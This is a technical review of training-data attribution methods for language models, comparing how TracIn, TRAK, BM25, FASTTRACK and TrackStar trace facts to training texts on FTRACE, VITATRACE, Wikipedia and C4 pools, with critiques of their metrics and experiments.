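BM25's score is almost the same as in the original study, but TracIn's is far below the 0.49 that Akyürek and colleagues got from fine-tuning checkpoints, and even below the 0.15 they got by returning any text with the same answer. The model was smaller this time, and the researchers warn against comparing exact numbers across the two studies. TracIn was probably also less well tuned. Akyürek and colleagues had picked the best layer, rescaled the gradients and used the cosine form, while *TRAK* describes its TracIn baseline as a plain dot product of randomly projected gradients. TRAK clearly beat this version of TracIn, but it might not beat the tuned version,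 since its score of 0.42 is also below 0.49.

### Removing the top-ranked texts and retraining

To find out why TRAK trailed BM25, the researchers deleted texts from the training set and fine-tuned again. They took 50 novel facts, which the pretrained model had all got wrong and the fine-tuned model had all got right. Then they made three reduced training sets:

- one without the 500 texts that TRAK ranked highest for each fact;
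- one without the 500 texts that BM25 ranked highest for each fact;
- one without any of the texts labelled as supporting one of the 50 facts.

The 500 texts for one fact overlapped with those for others, so the first two sets lost about 18,000 texts each instead of 25,000. The researchers fine-tuned several copies of the pretrained mT5-small on each reduced set and averaged their accuracy on the 50 facts.

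| Texts removed | Number removed | Number left | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 per fact | 17,914 | 1,542,539 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 per fact | 18,146 | 1,542,307 | 10% |
| All labelled supporting texts | 10,780 | 1,549,673 | 12% |

The models retrained without the labelled texts still answered 88% of the queries correctly. If those texts had taught the model these facts, accuracy should have dropped close to zero. Removing the texts TRAK chose lowered accuracy almost three times as much as removing the labelled texts. This comparison is somewhat unfair because TRAK's set was two thirds larger, but BM25's set was larger still, and removing it lowered accuracy the least.

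The effect of removing the labelled texts may be even smaller than 12%. The researchers measured each fall from 100%, the accuracy of the model they had used to choose the facts. That model may have got some of them right by chance, and another model trained on the same data might miss them. In a 2026 rerun of the test, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that models retrained on the full data missed about 14% of the chosen facts. If the same was true in 2023, chance alone could explain the falls of 10% and 12%, and removing the texts TRAK chose would account for a fall of about 20 points.

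*TRAK* offers three explanations for why the labelled texts mattered so little. Some labels may be wrong, though the researchers doubt that errors alone could produce such a large difference. The model may also combine facts from unlabelled texts. For example, it could infer which country has the largest pyramid from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. Or it may learn a pattern, such as calling a person from Korea "Korean" after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian.

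Saturation is a fourth possibility. If mT5 almost knew these facts from pretraining, many unrelated sentences could have brought them out equally well.

Results from the small Wikipedia models of Sindlinger and colleagues offer some support for the pattern explanation. Between 4% and 9% of the most influential sentences for a fact expressed the same relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany when the query was about the capital of France. Another 2% to 13% contained the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", but neither of the fact's entities. Far more sentences simply named one of the two entities.

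The researchers conclude that TRAK's low MRR is an artefact of the benchmark and that tracing a fact is a different task from tracing a model's behaviour. The second claim follows from the test. The labels are a poor guide to which texts influence this model, so an MRR of 0.42 is weak evidence of how well TRAK finds influential texts. TRAK's near-zero MRR on Chang and colleagues' much larger set of Wikipedia sentences is also weak evidence of this.

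But the removal test doesn't show that TRAK finds the sources of facts either. Removing texts that teach the model how to answer a whole class of questions, such as those about birthplaces, would also lower accuracy on the 50 facts. The original test measures accuracy only on those facts, so it can't distinguish losing particular facts from losing a general skill. The labelled texts are still the right target for someone who wants to know whether an answer has a source, even if deleting them wouldn't change the model's answers.

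### FASTTRACK's shared pool of 10,000 texts

Chen and colleagues start from the same mismatch between goal and labels. Because nobody can collect true labels for influence, they define fact tracing as finding training examples that support a fact, which people can check by reading. This definition doesn't require a method to use the traced model, and FASTTRACK doesn't use it.

Earlier tests had built a separate pool for each query, with about 500 candidates by Chen and colleagues' count. Chen and colleagues instead used one shared pool. They drew 100 queries at random, pooled all the supporting texts for those queries, and added random training texts to bring the total to 10,000. Every method searched this pool for every query.

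In a shared pool, the supporting texts for one query are distractors for the other 99. If two queries ask where different people were born, each person's biography is a distractor for the other query. These distractors are hard for a method that matches texts by relation or answer, as TracIn tends to, but easy for BM25, which can tell them apart by name. They may also fill much of the pool. At the dataset's average of 83 supporting texts per query, 100 queries would add about 8,300. BM25's results suggest that a typical query has fewer, perhaps 25, but the texts for 100 such queries would still make up a quarter of the pool.

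The shared pool leaves out the distractors that Akyürek and colleagues had chosen to be difficult, such as BM25's top 100 for each query. A random sample of fewer than 10,000 texts from more than a million would contain, on average, less than one of those 100. So although the new pool is more than 20 times larger, it is probably easier for BM25. BM25 ranked a supporting text first for 83% of queries in the new pool, so its MRR was at least 0.83, compared with 0.78 in the original small pools. This comparison is rough because the queries were different.

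Without BM25's top 100 in the pool, the argument for extending results to the full training set no longer holds. BM25's score could be lower on the full set, just like any other method's.

### Clustering the texts and checking them with GPT-4

FASTTRACK first organises the pool, which it has to do only once. A clustering algorithm uses vectors from an embedding model to split the texts into ten groups of similar texts. It keeps splitting the larger groups until none has more than 100 texts. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then reads each group and writes five to ten key phrases for it.

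For each query, FASTTRACK looks for groups whose key phrases roughly match the query's words. It finds five groups on average, with about 20 texts each. GPT-4 reads these texts in batches of 15 and scores each one 1 if it supports the fact and 0 if not. FASTTRACK returns every text scored 1, at a cost of roughly $0.40 per query.

This cost depends on how many groups match, so it need not grow in proportion to the pool, but the preparation does. At 20 texts per group, the 365 million passages of C4 would need about 18 million GPT-4 calls just to write the key phrases. Chen and colleagues recommend the method for smaller training sets, such as those for continued pretraining.

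FASTTRACK returns a set of texts without ranking them, so Chen and colleagues report precision (the share of returned texts that support the fact), recall (the share of all supporting texts that the method returned) and F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the ranking methods, the FASTTRACK paper uses the cutoff that gave the best F1. VITATRACE is the paper's second test set. The last row shows what FASTTRACK would score if GPT-4 made no mistakes in the final check.

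| Method | FTRACE-TREx: precision | Recall | F1 | VITATRACE: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.02 | not tested | | |
| Embed | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| BM25 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FASTTRACK | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| FASTTRACK with a perfect final check | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

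FASTTRACK is clearly ahead, but by less than Chen and colleagues state in their abstract. The F1 improvement is more than 100% in the abstract, but in the table it is 80% on FTRACE-TREx and 65% on VITATRACE.

Part of FASTTRACK's lead comes from the scoring. BM25's precision and recall on FTRACE-TREx are computed over its top 25 texts. If a query has only five supporting texts, a list of 25 can't reach an F1 above 0.33, even if it includes all five. FASTTRACK can return as many texts as it finds. Its prompt also helps it match the labels, because it includes a worked example of the odd relation "is a legal term in". In the example, a sentence about a member of the Scottish Parliament counts as support for the claim that this title is a legal term in Scotland.

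Having GPT-4 check BM25's top 100 texts would have been a useful comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much the clustering adds beyond GPT-4's checks.

TracIn did much worse than in the small pools. The text it ranked first supported the fact for only 19% of queries. For a query about the Comptroller of Maryland, it ranked second a list of states where something "is found", with "Maryland" blanked out. Chen and colleagues explain that gradients are comparable only when the query and the training text have the same kind of blank, so TracIn misses a sentence that states the fact but has a different part blanked out. That explains the low recall, since they count every version of a supporting sentence. It explains the wrong first-ranked texts less well, because a version with the right blank is often in the pool too.

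BM25 depended heavily on wording. After Chen and colleagues rephrased the queries with a paraphrasing model, the share of queries for which BM25 ranked a supporting text first fell from 83% to 62%, and its recall within the top 25 fell from 0.52 to 0.42. They report that FASTTRACK's precision and recall did not change.

### Contradictory texts from VitaminC

FTRACE-TREx contains few contradictions, but real training data has many. Chen and colleagues therefore built VITATRACE from VitaminC, a dataset of Wikipedia revisions in which one version of a passage supports a claim and another refutes it. They used claims as queries and 10,000 passages as the pool. They checked the supporting passages for 100 queries by hand.

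Shared words do not reliably show whether a passage supports a claim. One claim is that the company Alloy Digital has more than 100 million unique visitors a month. BM25's top-ranked passage supports this with a figure of 221 million, but its second-ranked passage contradicts it with a figure of 95 million. GPT-4 can compare the numbers, but it made mistakes with dates. For example, it treated a count of 182 COVID-19 cases in Kerala on 28 March as proof that there had been more than 20 by 14 March.

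VITATRACE tests whether a method can find evidence, but not whether a model learned from it. BM25 and FASTTRACK ran without a trained model to trace, and Chen and colleagues left out TracIn because the claims and passages don't fit its fill-in-the-blank format.

The FASTTRACK paper also enlarged this pool to 100,000 texts. FASTTRACK's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.88 and BM25's from 0.55 to 0.53. The 90,000 extra texts were chosen to be irrelevant to the queries, so the small drops don't show how either method would perform on a larger pool with many texts that seem relevant but aren't.

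## TrackStar on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences

A pool of 10,000 texts, like the one used for FASTTRACK, still leaves out most of the sentences that could mislead a method. In October 2024, Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which compresses gradients enough to search much larger pools. They ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 queries and presented the results at ICLR 2025. Text search was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences TrackStar found raised the model's probability of the right answer more.

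### A pool the model did not train on

The eight-billion-parameter model predicts text from left to right. Chang and colleagues trained it from scratch on two passes through C4 and did not fine-tune it on the Wikipedia sentences. A gradient score in this test therefore estimates how training on a sentence would change the finished model, whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

The sentences come from TREx, as in FTRACE, but each fact has only 2.5 labelled supporting sentences on average, compared with 83 examples per query in FTRACE. A sentence counts as supporting a fact if TREx marks the fact's subject, object and relation in it. Because TREx misses many mentions, Chang and colleagues also accept a sentence that names both entities if it comes from an article opening that states the fact. They acknowledge that this slightly favours methods that match words.

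The queries cover both rare and common facts. Chang and colleagues counted the C4 passages that name both entities of each fact, and sorted the facts into six bands, from 1–10 passages up to 100,000–1,000,000. They drew 1,000 facts from each band except the highest, which yielded only 415. They also limited the number of facts that share an answer, such as "USA", and the number that all three of their models (154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters) got wrong. The largest model answers about 71% of the chosen queries correctly, compared with 32.4% of the wider set of facts. Every query contains the correct answer, even if the model would give a different one.

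### How TrackStar scores a sentence

TrackStar combines the cosine and inverse-Hessian forms of the influence score. It turns each text into a corrected gradient *G(z)* and takes the cosine between the sentence's vector and the query's:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{g(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \mathcal{I}_{\text{TrackStar}}(z,q) = \frac{G(q)^{\top}G(z)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert\,\lVert G(z)\rVert}$$

**Loss gradient.** The gradient *g(z)* sums over all the tokens in a candidate sentence, but only over the answer tokens in a query. It covers every parameter except those in the embedding layer, so TrackStar cannot match words directly through that layer as TracIn could on FTRACE.

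**Optimizer correction.** *V* holds the average squared gradient for each parameter, which the training algorithm Adafactor already tracks. Dividing a gradient by the square root of *V* scales each entry relative to its usual size. An entry of 5 becomes 0.5 if 10 is typical for that parameter, and an entry of 0.2 becomes 2 if 0.1 is typical. TrackStar divides the gradients of both texts this way, so each product in the score is divided by *V*. This is equivalent to using a Hessian with *V* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The division has to happen before compression because compression mixes the parameters together.

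**Random projection.** *P* compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Chang and colleagues group the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and treat two kinds of weights in each block separately, which gives 16 gradient matrices. They multiply each matrix *W* by a small random matrix on either side:

$$P_0\,W\,P_1^{\top}$$

The result is a 64 by 64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers. Projecting from both sides saves a lot of memory. For a 4,096 by 16,384 gradient matrix, the two random matrices have 1.3 million entries in total, while a single matrix that did the same job in one step would have 275 billion. At four bytes per number, the compressed gradients of all 19.6 million sentences take up about 5.1 terabytes, compared with more than 600 petabytes for the full gradients.

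The compression still reduces accuracy somewhat. Scores for the two smaller models had almost stopped improving at 65,536 numbers, but scores for the largest model were still rising, so TrackStar would probably score higher with more storage.

**Mixed Hessian correction.** The matrix *R* does the same job as the one in TRAK: it reduces the weight of directions in which many gradients are large. When Chang and colleagues computed it from the candidate sentences alone, many of the top results still resembled the template of the prompt rather than the fact. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the gradients of the queries:

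$$R = \lambda R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{sentences}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.90$$

As an invented example, suppose that the average squared gradient of the queries is 100 along a direction that reflects the template and 0.1 along one that reflects a particular name. For the candidate sentences, it is 1 along both directions. A matrix computed from the sentences alone gives the two directions equal weight. The mixed matrix has the value 90.1 for the template and 0.19 for the name, so the name gets about 470 times as much weight as the template in the dot product.

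Using the query matrix alone would overcorrect, giving enormous weights to directions that hardly occur in the queries. Chang and colleagues chose λ so that the correction suppresses roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 directions in the query gradients. The correction makes a sentence's score for the Carleton College query depend on the other 5,414 queries, so tracing a single fact this way requires a set of similar prompts.

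**Unit length.** Finally, the cosine compares only the directions of the two corrected gradients.

The software library Bergson has since automated the procedure. According to its *Trackstar* documentation, one command computes the two matrices, mixes them and scores the training set.

### TRAK's fall from 0.401 to 0.001

Chang and colleagues also reimplemented TRAK. With 300 distractors per query, their version had an MRR of 0.401, close to the original study's 0.42. On the 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001.

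They trace most of this failure to the way TRAK handles texts with many tokens. TRAK uses the gradient of the log-odds *f* instead of the loss *L*. If the model gives token *t* the probability *p*<sub>t</sub>, the two gradients are related by:

$$\nabla L_t = -(1-p_t)\,\nabla f_t$$

The gradient of a whole sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-odds gradients, each multiplied by that token's own factor, 1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>. TRAK instead adds up the log-odds gradients first and multiplies the total by the average factor.

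Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.2. The correct factors are 0.01 and 0.8, because the model has almost nothing left to learn from the predictable token. TRAK uses their average, 0.405, for both, so the predictable token counts about 40 times as much as it should. Ordinary sentences contain many predictable tokens, such as the ends of long words, and these can outweigh the few tokens that carry the fact.

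When Chang and colleagues applied the factor to each token separately, the MRR on the full set rose from 0.001 to 0.122. The other flaw they identify is that TRAK does not scale its gradients to unit length. A version that used loss gradients, a matrix computed from the candidate sentences, and unit-length scaling reached an MRR of 0.290.

This diagnosis explains why TRAK did badly on the full set, but not how much of the fall is due to the size of the pool. Chang and colleagues do not say which model or queries they used for the small pool. If they repeated the FTRACE setup, several other things changed as well:

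- The FTRACE model had trained on the candidate texts, while the eight-billion-parameter model had trained on C4.
- An FTRACE training example has one blank, and only the few tokens in the blank enter the gradient. TRAK's average factor does little harm there, but it matters much more when every token of a sentence counts.
- FTRACE queries have far more supporting texts. If 83 supporting texts and 300 distractors are in random order, the first supporting text comes at about rank 5 on average. With three supporting texts, it comes at about rank 76.
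- The original TRAK test averaged the scores of ten fine-tuned models, whereas this test relied on a single pretrained one.

The scoring may also differ slightly. On the full set, Chang and colleagues retrieved only the top ten sentences for each query, so a supporting sentence ranked 11th or lower probably counted as zero. Counting those sentences could add at most 0.09 to TRAK's MRR.

If the small-pool run instead used the same model and queries as the full run, the size of the pool would be the main difference and could explain the whole fall. If one distractor in 200 outranked the best supporting sentence, the MRR could be about 0.4 on the small pool and close to zero on the full set. Separating the causes would require enlarging the pool step by step while keeping the model, queries and formula fixed.

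### Text search against gradient methods

BM25 and Gecko, the two best methods at finding supporting sentences, do not use the traced model. Gecko is an embedding model that turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers and ranks sentences by their similarity to the query. Recall@10 in this table is the share of queries with at least one supporting sentence in the top ten. The tail-patch column gives the average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points.

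| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Gradient dot product, no corrections | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35 |
| Unit length | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65 |
| Unit length, *R* from sentences | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85 |
| Unit length, optimizer correction | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71 |
| Unit length, optimizer correction, *R* from sentences | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87 |
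| TrackStar (the same with mixed *R*) | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 |
| Labelled supporting sentences | | | +0.52 |

TrackStar trails both text-search methods by more than 0.2 in MRR, but its recall is still impressive for such a large pool. For about half of the queries, it ranked a supporting sentence in the top ten out of 19.6 million.

Gecko's lead over BM25 depends on the wording of the prompts. The original templates end in phrases such as "was born in the city of:". When Chang and colleagues shortened them to forms like "was born in", BM25 led Gecko by an MRR of 0.617 to 0.593. BM25 also led, by 0.603 to 0.579, when they put the name later, as in "The birthplace of … is". TrackStar scored below both methods with all three sets of templates, and its MRR fell to 0.331 with the shortened templates and 0.299 with the reordered ones.

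Scaling gradients to unit length is the correction that matters most, raising MRR from 0.064 to 0.266. Without it, a gradient method is nearly useless at this scale. Adding the optimizer correction or the sentence-based matrix separately raises MRR by only another 0.034 or 0.024. Using both gives 0.295, no better than the optimizer correction alone, which is plausible because both approximate the same Hessian. With 5,415 queries, differences of less than about 0.01 mean little.

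Mixing the query gradients into *R* adds another 0.07, which is well beyond chance. Adding the sentence-based matrix to unit length raises the tail-patch score by 0.20 points, but the mixing adds only 0.03. Mixing therefore mainly helps TrackStar find sentences about the right fact, and does little to help it find sentences that raise the answer's probability.

In their conference slides, Chang and colleagues match several rows of the table to earlier methods. The uncorrected dot product is close to the original TracIn with a single checkpoint. The row combining unit length with the optimizer correction is close to the version of TracIn that scored 0.49 to 0.62 on the small pools of Akyürek and colleagues, though the model, queries and number of supporting texts also differed.

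TrackStar's MRR was higher for larger models and rose during training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on texts that state a fact. But the pool is not the model's training data, so the gradients of a better model may simply distinguish names and relations more sharply, as the vectors of a better embedding model would.

The scores for individual facts fit this simpler explanation. TrackStar's MRR was 0.358 on facts the model got right and 0.379 on facts it got wrong. If its rankings depended on where the model had learned a fact, they should have been worse for facts the model did not seem to know. Chang and colleagues suggest that saturation explains the slight difference. Either way, TrackStar can get a high MRR on this test even when the model has not learned the fact.

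### The tail-patch score

To measure influence directly, Chang and colleagues would have had to delete sentences and retrain, which is too expensive for a model of this size. They add training instead. Starting from the finished model, they take one training step on one retrieved sentence, with the same settings as in pretraining, and measure the change in the probability of the answer *a*. They then restore the model and repeat this for each of the top ten sentences:

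$$\text{tail-patch} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big(p_{\theta_i}(a\mid q)-p_{\theta}(a\mid q)\Big)$$

Here θ stands for the finished model's parameters and θ<sub>i</sub> for the parameters after a step on the sentence at rank *i*. If a step raises the probability of "USA" from 30% to 31%, the sentence contributes one percentage point.

TrackStar's top ten sentences each raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.41 for BM25's. The labelled supporting sentences, which state the fact, raised it by only 0.52. TrackStar's top-ranked sentence alone added 1.90 points, compared with 0.94 for Gecko, 0.89 for a labelled sentence and 0.81 for BM25. With the reworded prompts, TrackStar's score was again at least twice that of BM25.

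Chang and colleagues conclude that the texts that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model. The removal test in *TRAK* pointed the same way, since deleting the labelled texts hardly changed the model's answers. The tail-patch result, however, depends heavily on what the model already knows:

| Sentences from | Facts the model got right | Facts the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
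| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |
| Labelled supporting sentences | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |

TrackStar's sentences helped more than twice as much as the labelled ones on facts the model got right, but only about 1.3 times as much on facts it got wrong. A sentence that states a fact can help little if the model has already learned that fact. The overall gap between 0.90 and 0.52 therefore arises partly because a finished model was tested mostly on facts it had learned.

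### What one extra step can miss

The sentence that taught the model a fact can have a low tail-patch score. Suppose the model learned from a sentence early in training that Carleton College is in the USA, and now gives that answer a probability of 99%. Another training step on the same sentence can raise the probability by at most one percentage point. Without that sentence in the training data, the model might never have learned the answer, but the tail-patch score doesn't measure the effect of removing a sentence.

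A sentence the model never read can also have a high score, and in this experiment that may be true of many sentences in the pool. The score does not distinguish between the model learning a fact and the model becoming more likely to give a certain answer. A text that repeats "USA" many times might raise the probability of "USA" for every college in the world. One way to check would be to measure the same answer's probability on unrelated prompts after each step.

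Gradient methods also have a built-in advantage. A training step moves each parameter roughly in proportion to *g(z)*/√*V*, so the answer's log-probability changes by about:

$$\Delta\log p(a\mid q) \approx \eta\; g(q)^{\top}\frac{g(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

This measure is close to the gradient score that TrackStar computes from the same checkpoint, so it is not surprising that BM25 does worse on it.

Despite this advantage, the uncorrected dot product scored +0.35, below BM25. Scaling to unit length and using the mixed matrix both improve the tail-patch score. Chang and colleagues find this surprising, because both corrections penalise sentences that change the model a lot in general, and such sentences might be expected to change the answer too. They suggest that the corrections remove noise. Adafactor may be another reason, because its standard form limits the size of an update, so a sentence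 with a huge gradient does not get an equally huge training step.

Retraining tests on smaller models give the tail-patch score some support. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. The two scores mostly agreed across the methods tested, except for RepSim, which compares internal representations. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the plain dot product had a correlation of 0.058 with the retraining results and TrackStar had 0.262, so TrackStar's corrections also help predict what happens when texts are removed.

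LoGRA, which is similar to the version with unit length and *R* from sentences, did better still in that test, at 0.312. TrackStar's additional corrections may help mainly when queries share a template, as they do in fact tracing. Li and colleagues used ordinary passages of text as queries.

Other studies have changed the measure, so their figures are not comparable. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes a single step on a batch of the top 128 texts and reports the change in log-probability. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point, but the first adds 0.69 to the log-probability and the second adds 0.02.

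With another variant of the score, BM25 beats TrackStar by a wide margin. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences it generated. They took one training step on the top *k* texts together and measured the change in the sentence's probability as a percentage of its original value. With only the top text, the change was 159.1% for BM25, 3.9% for TrackStar and 1.6% for a random text. With the top ten, TrackStar did about as well as random texts, at 8.9% against 8.8%.

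Berdoz and colleagues count a fall in probability as influence too, and they ran TrackStar without the mixed matrix. For a sentence about ancient Rome, TrackStar's top result was a list of rulers in the British Isles, so the method was clearly working badly on this model. The choice of query also helps BM25, because a whole generated sentence can repeat long phrases from the training data, and a training step on a text with those phrases makes all of their words more probable. In Chang and colleagues' queries, only the answer counts, and it is often a single name that appears in thousands of other texts.

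## TrackStar on all of C4, the text the model was trained on

The eight-billion-parameter model was trained only on C4, so the pool of Wikipedia sentences may not have included the sources of its facts, which would have put TrackStar at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues therefore ran the same 5,415 queries against all 365 million passages of C4. Text search again found more passages that state the fact, and TrackStar again found passages that raised the answer's probability more.

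### Ranking every training passage

C4 passages are much longer than Wikipedia sentences, averaging about 440 tokens and running up to 2,048. TrackStar still compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, or about 150 per token of text, and the index takes up 87 terabytes. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the text of C4 takes up only 305 gigabytes when compressed.

Each model checkpoint needs its own index. Chang and colleagues compared every query with every passage, about two trillion comparisons in all, without first narrowing the pool to passages that shared words with the query.

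On C4, TrackStar gives the query matrix a weight of 0.99 in its mixed correction, up from 0.90 on the smaller pool. C4's longer texts have larger gradients, so at 0.90 the C4 matrix would have outweighed the query matrix.

Gradients for C4 take so much computation that Chang and colleagues tested only two reduced versions of TrackStar. "Gradient cosine" leaves out the correction matrix, and "gradient dot product" also leaves out the scaling to unit length. Both keep the optimizer correction, so this dot product differs slightly from the one that scored 0.064 on Wikipedia without that correction.

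### Labelling passages with an entailment model

Chang and colleagues labeled the C4 passages with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The model was an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's language model T5, fine-tuned on a public set of hard entailment questions and on synthetic examples.

They split each retrieved passage *d* into sentences *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and moved a window of three sentences along it. The entailment model gave every window a score *E* for how well it supports the query *q*, meaning the prompt with its answer filled in. The passage kept its highest score:

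$$S(d,q) = \max_i \; E\big(s_i\,s_{i+1}\,s_{i+2},\; q\big)$$

A passage counts as supporting if *S* is at least 0.5, so one sentence that places Carleton College in the USA is enough, wherever it appears in a long page. But the window misses a fact if the name is too far from the answer, as can happen in a biography that names its subject once and then uses "she". Long passages also have more windows, and so more chances of a false match.

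To check the model's labels, Chang and colleagues judged 100 passages it had labeled as supporting a fact and 100 it had not, without seeing the labels. They report 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. In slightly more than half of the mistakes, the passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it.

### Scores on C4 and on Wikipedia

In this table, as before, Recall@10 is the share of queries with at least one supporting passage in the top ten, and tail-patch scores are in percentage points.

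| Method | C4: MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch | Wikipedia: MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54 | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04 | not tested | | |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95 | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11 | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 |

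BM25 and Gecko swapped ranks between the Wikipedia sentences and C4. Their order on the Wikipedia sentences already depended on how Chang and colleagues worded the prompts, so the swap is weak evidence of anything particular to C4.

For about half of the queries, TrackStar ranked a supporting passage in its top ten out of 365 million, which is impressive for a method that has no direct way to match words. Its first passage supports the fact much less often. If the MRR gives no credit for supporting passages below tenth place, the MRR and recall together imply that the first passage supports the fact for between 16% and 32% of queries, compared with 53% to 67% for BM25.

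The dot product fails almost completely. A passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, so long passages tend to have large gradients, and Chang and colleagues found that the top results were filled with long, irrelevant texts. Lengths vary less in a pool of single sentences, which may be why the uncorrected dot product did somewhat better there.

Labelling errors could change the recall figures considerably. If 11% of the passages marked as non-supporting did state the fact, and these errors were independent, a list of ten such passages would include at least one that did state the fact 69% of the time. TrackStar's recall would then rise from 0.515 to about 0.85 and BM25's from 0.845 to about 0.95, shrinking the gap from 33 points to 10. Real errors probably cluster on certain queries, so the true shift should be smaller.

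False positives from the entailment model probably raise the scores of text search more than TrackStar's. For 98.5% of queries, the model marked none of the dot product's top ten passages as support, so it rarely marks irrelevant text as support. Its false positives must mostly be passages close to the fact, and BM25 and Gecko return many of these. Even if 13% of BM25's first hits were wrong and no correct passage took their place, its MRR would still be about 0.60.

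Tail-patch scores were roughly twice as high on C4 for every method that Chang and colleagues tested on both pools. The ratio of TrackStar's score to BM25's grew only from 2.2 to 2.5. Scores may be higher on C4 because its passages are longer and can mention the answer several times, or because they look more like the text for which the model's training settings were chosen.

The higher scores are a little surprising, because the model had already trained on each of these passages twice. The extra step measures what a third pass would add, which may differ greatly from what the first pass taught. Using C4 does remove one weakness of the Wikipedia test, where a sentence the model had never trained on could get a high score.

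Chang and colleagues could have compared support and influence more directly by using their labels to split TrackStar's passages into those that state the fact and those that don't, then reporting a tail-patch score for each group. This would show how much stating the fact matters among passages that the same method chose. Comparing TrackStar with BM25 can't show this, because the two methods' passages also differ in length, style and topic.

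### Why the two pools don't isolate the training mismatch

If the training mismatch were the main reason that TrackStar trailed text search on Wikipedia, it should have caught up on C4. Instead, BM25's lead in MRR grew from 0.23 to 0.35, and Gecko's from 0.26 to 0.30. This counts somewhat against the mismatch as an explanation, but four other things changed along with it:

- **Pool size.** C4 has almost 19 times as many texts, so there are many more distractors that could outrank the source.
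- **Supporting passages.** To match the Wikipedia pool's 2.5 labelled sentences per fact in proportion, a fact would need about 47 supporting passages in C4. Many probably have more, since 3,415 of the 5,415 queries concern facts whose two entities appear together in over 100 passages. For the 1,000 rarest facts, which have ten such passages at most, C4 is the harder pool.
- **Length.** A page is more likely than a sentence to contain the fact somewhere, but the sentence that states it contributes only a small part of the page's gradient.
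- **Labels.** The entailment model can recognise a paraphrase that the TREx labels miss, but it also marks some passages that only come close.

The larger pool should lower every method's scores, and the extra supporting passages should raise them. BM25's higher MRR suggests that the extra passages had the stronger effect on its score. For TrackStar the two effects nearly cancelled out, which could mask a benefit from searching the true training data.

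A cleaner experiment would vary only what the model trained on, keeping the corpus, passage length and labels fixed. Researchers could train a new model on a random half of C4, then use TrackStar to rank passages from both halves together. If TrackStar ranked supporting passages from the training half higher than those from the withheld half, the difference would measure the effect of having trained on them.

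### How much Wikipedia C4 contains

The mismatch in the Wikipedia test was only partial, because C4 includes many Wikipedia pages. *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study mentioned above, found that English Wikipedia is C4's second-largest source of tokens, after Google's patent site. The Washington Post (2023) also ranked the patent site first and Wikipedia second after merging each site's mobile and language versions.

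Wikipedia's own site ranks second in C4 but supplies only a small share of the text. Thompson (2022), in *What's in my AI?*, estimated from a chart in the study that the largest site, Google's patent site, supplies about 750 million tokens, or 0.48% of C4, so Wikipedia's must supply less. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*, two Washington Post journalists write that the 1,000 largest sites account for only 8% of the tokens.

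The training mismatch depends more on the share of Wikipedia's sentences that are in C4 than on the share of C4 that comes from Wikipedia. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that, ignoring capitals and punctuation, C4 contains word-for-word copies of 53.6% of the sentences in QNLI, a benchmark in which models judge whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. QNLI is not a random sample of Wikipedia, so the share could be quite different for the 19.6 million sentences in TREx.

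An exact match also misses sentences that editors have since reworded. C4 comes from a single web crawl in April 2019, and *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a language model for finance, notes that C4's copies of Wikipedia are out of date. The Wikipedia pool therefore mixed sentences that the model had trained on, sentences it had seen in a slightly different form and sentences it had never seen. Chang and colleagues do not separate these groups, though they could have done so by searching C4 for each sentence.

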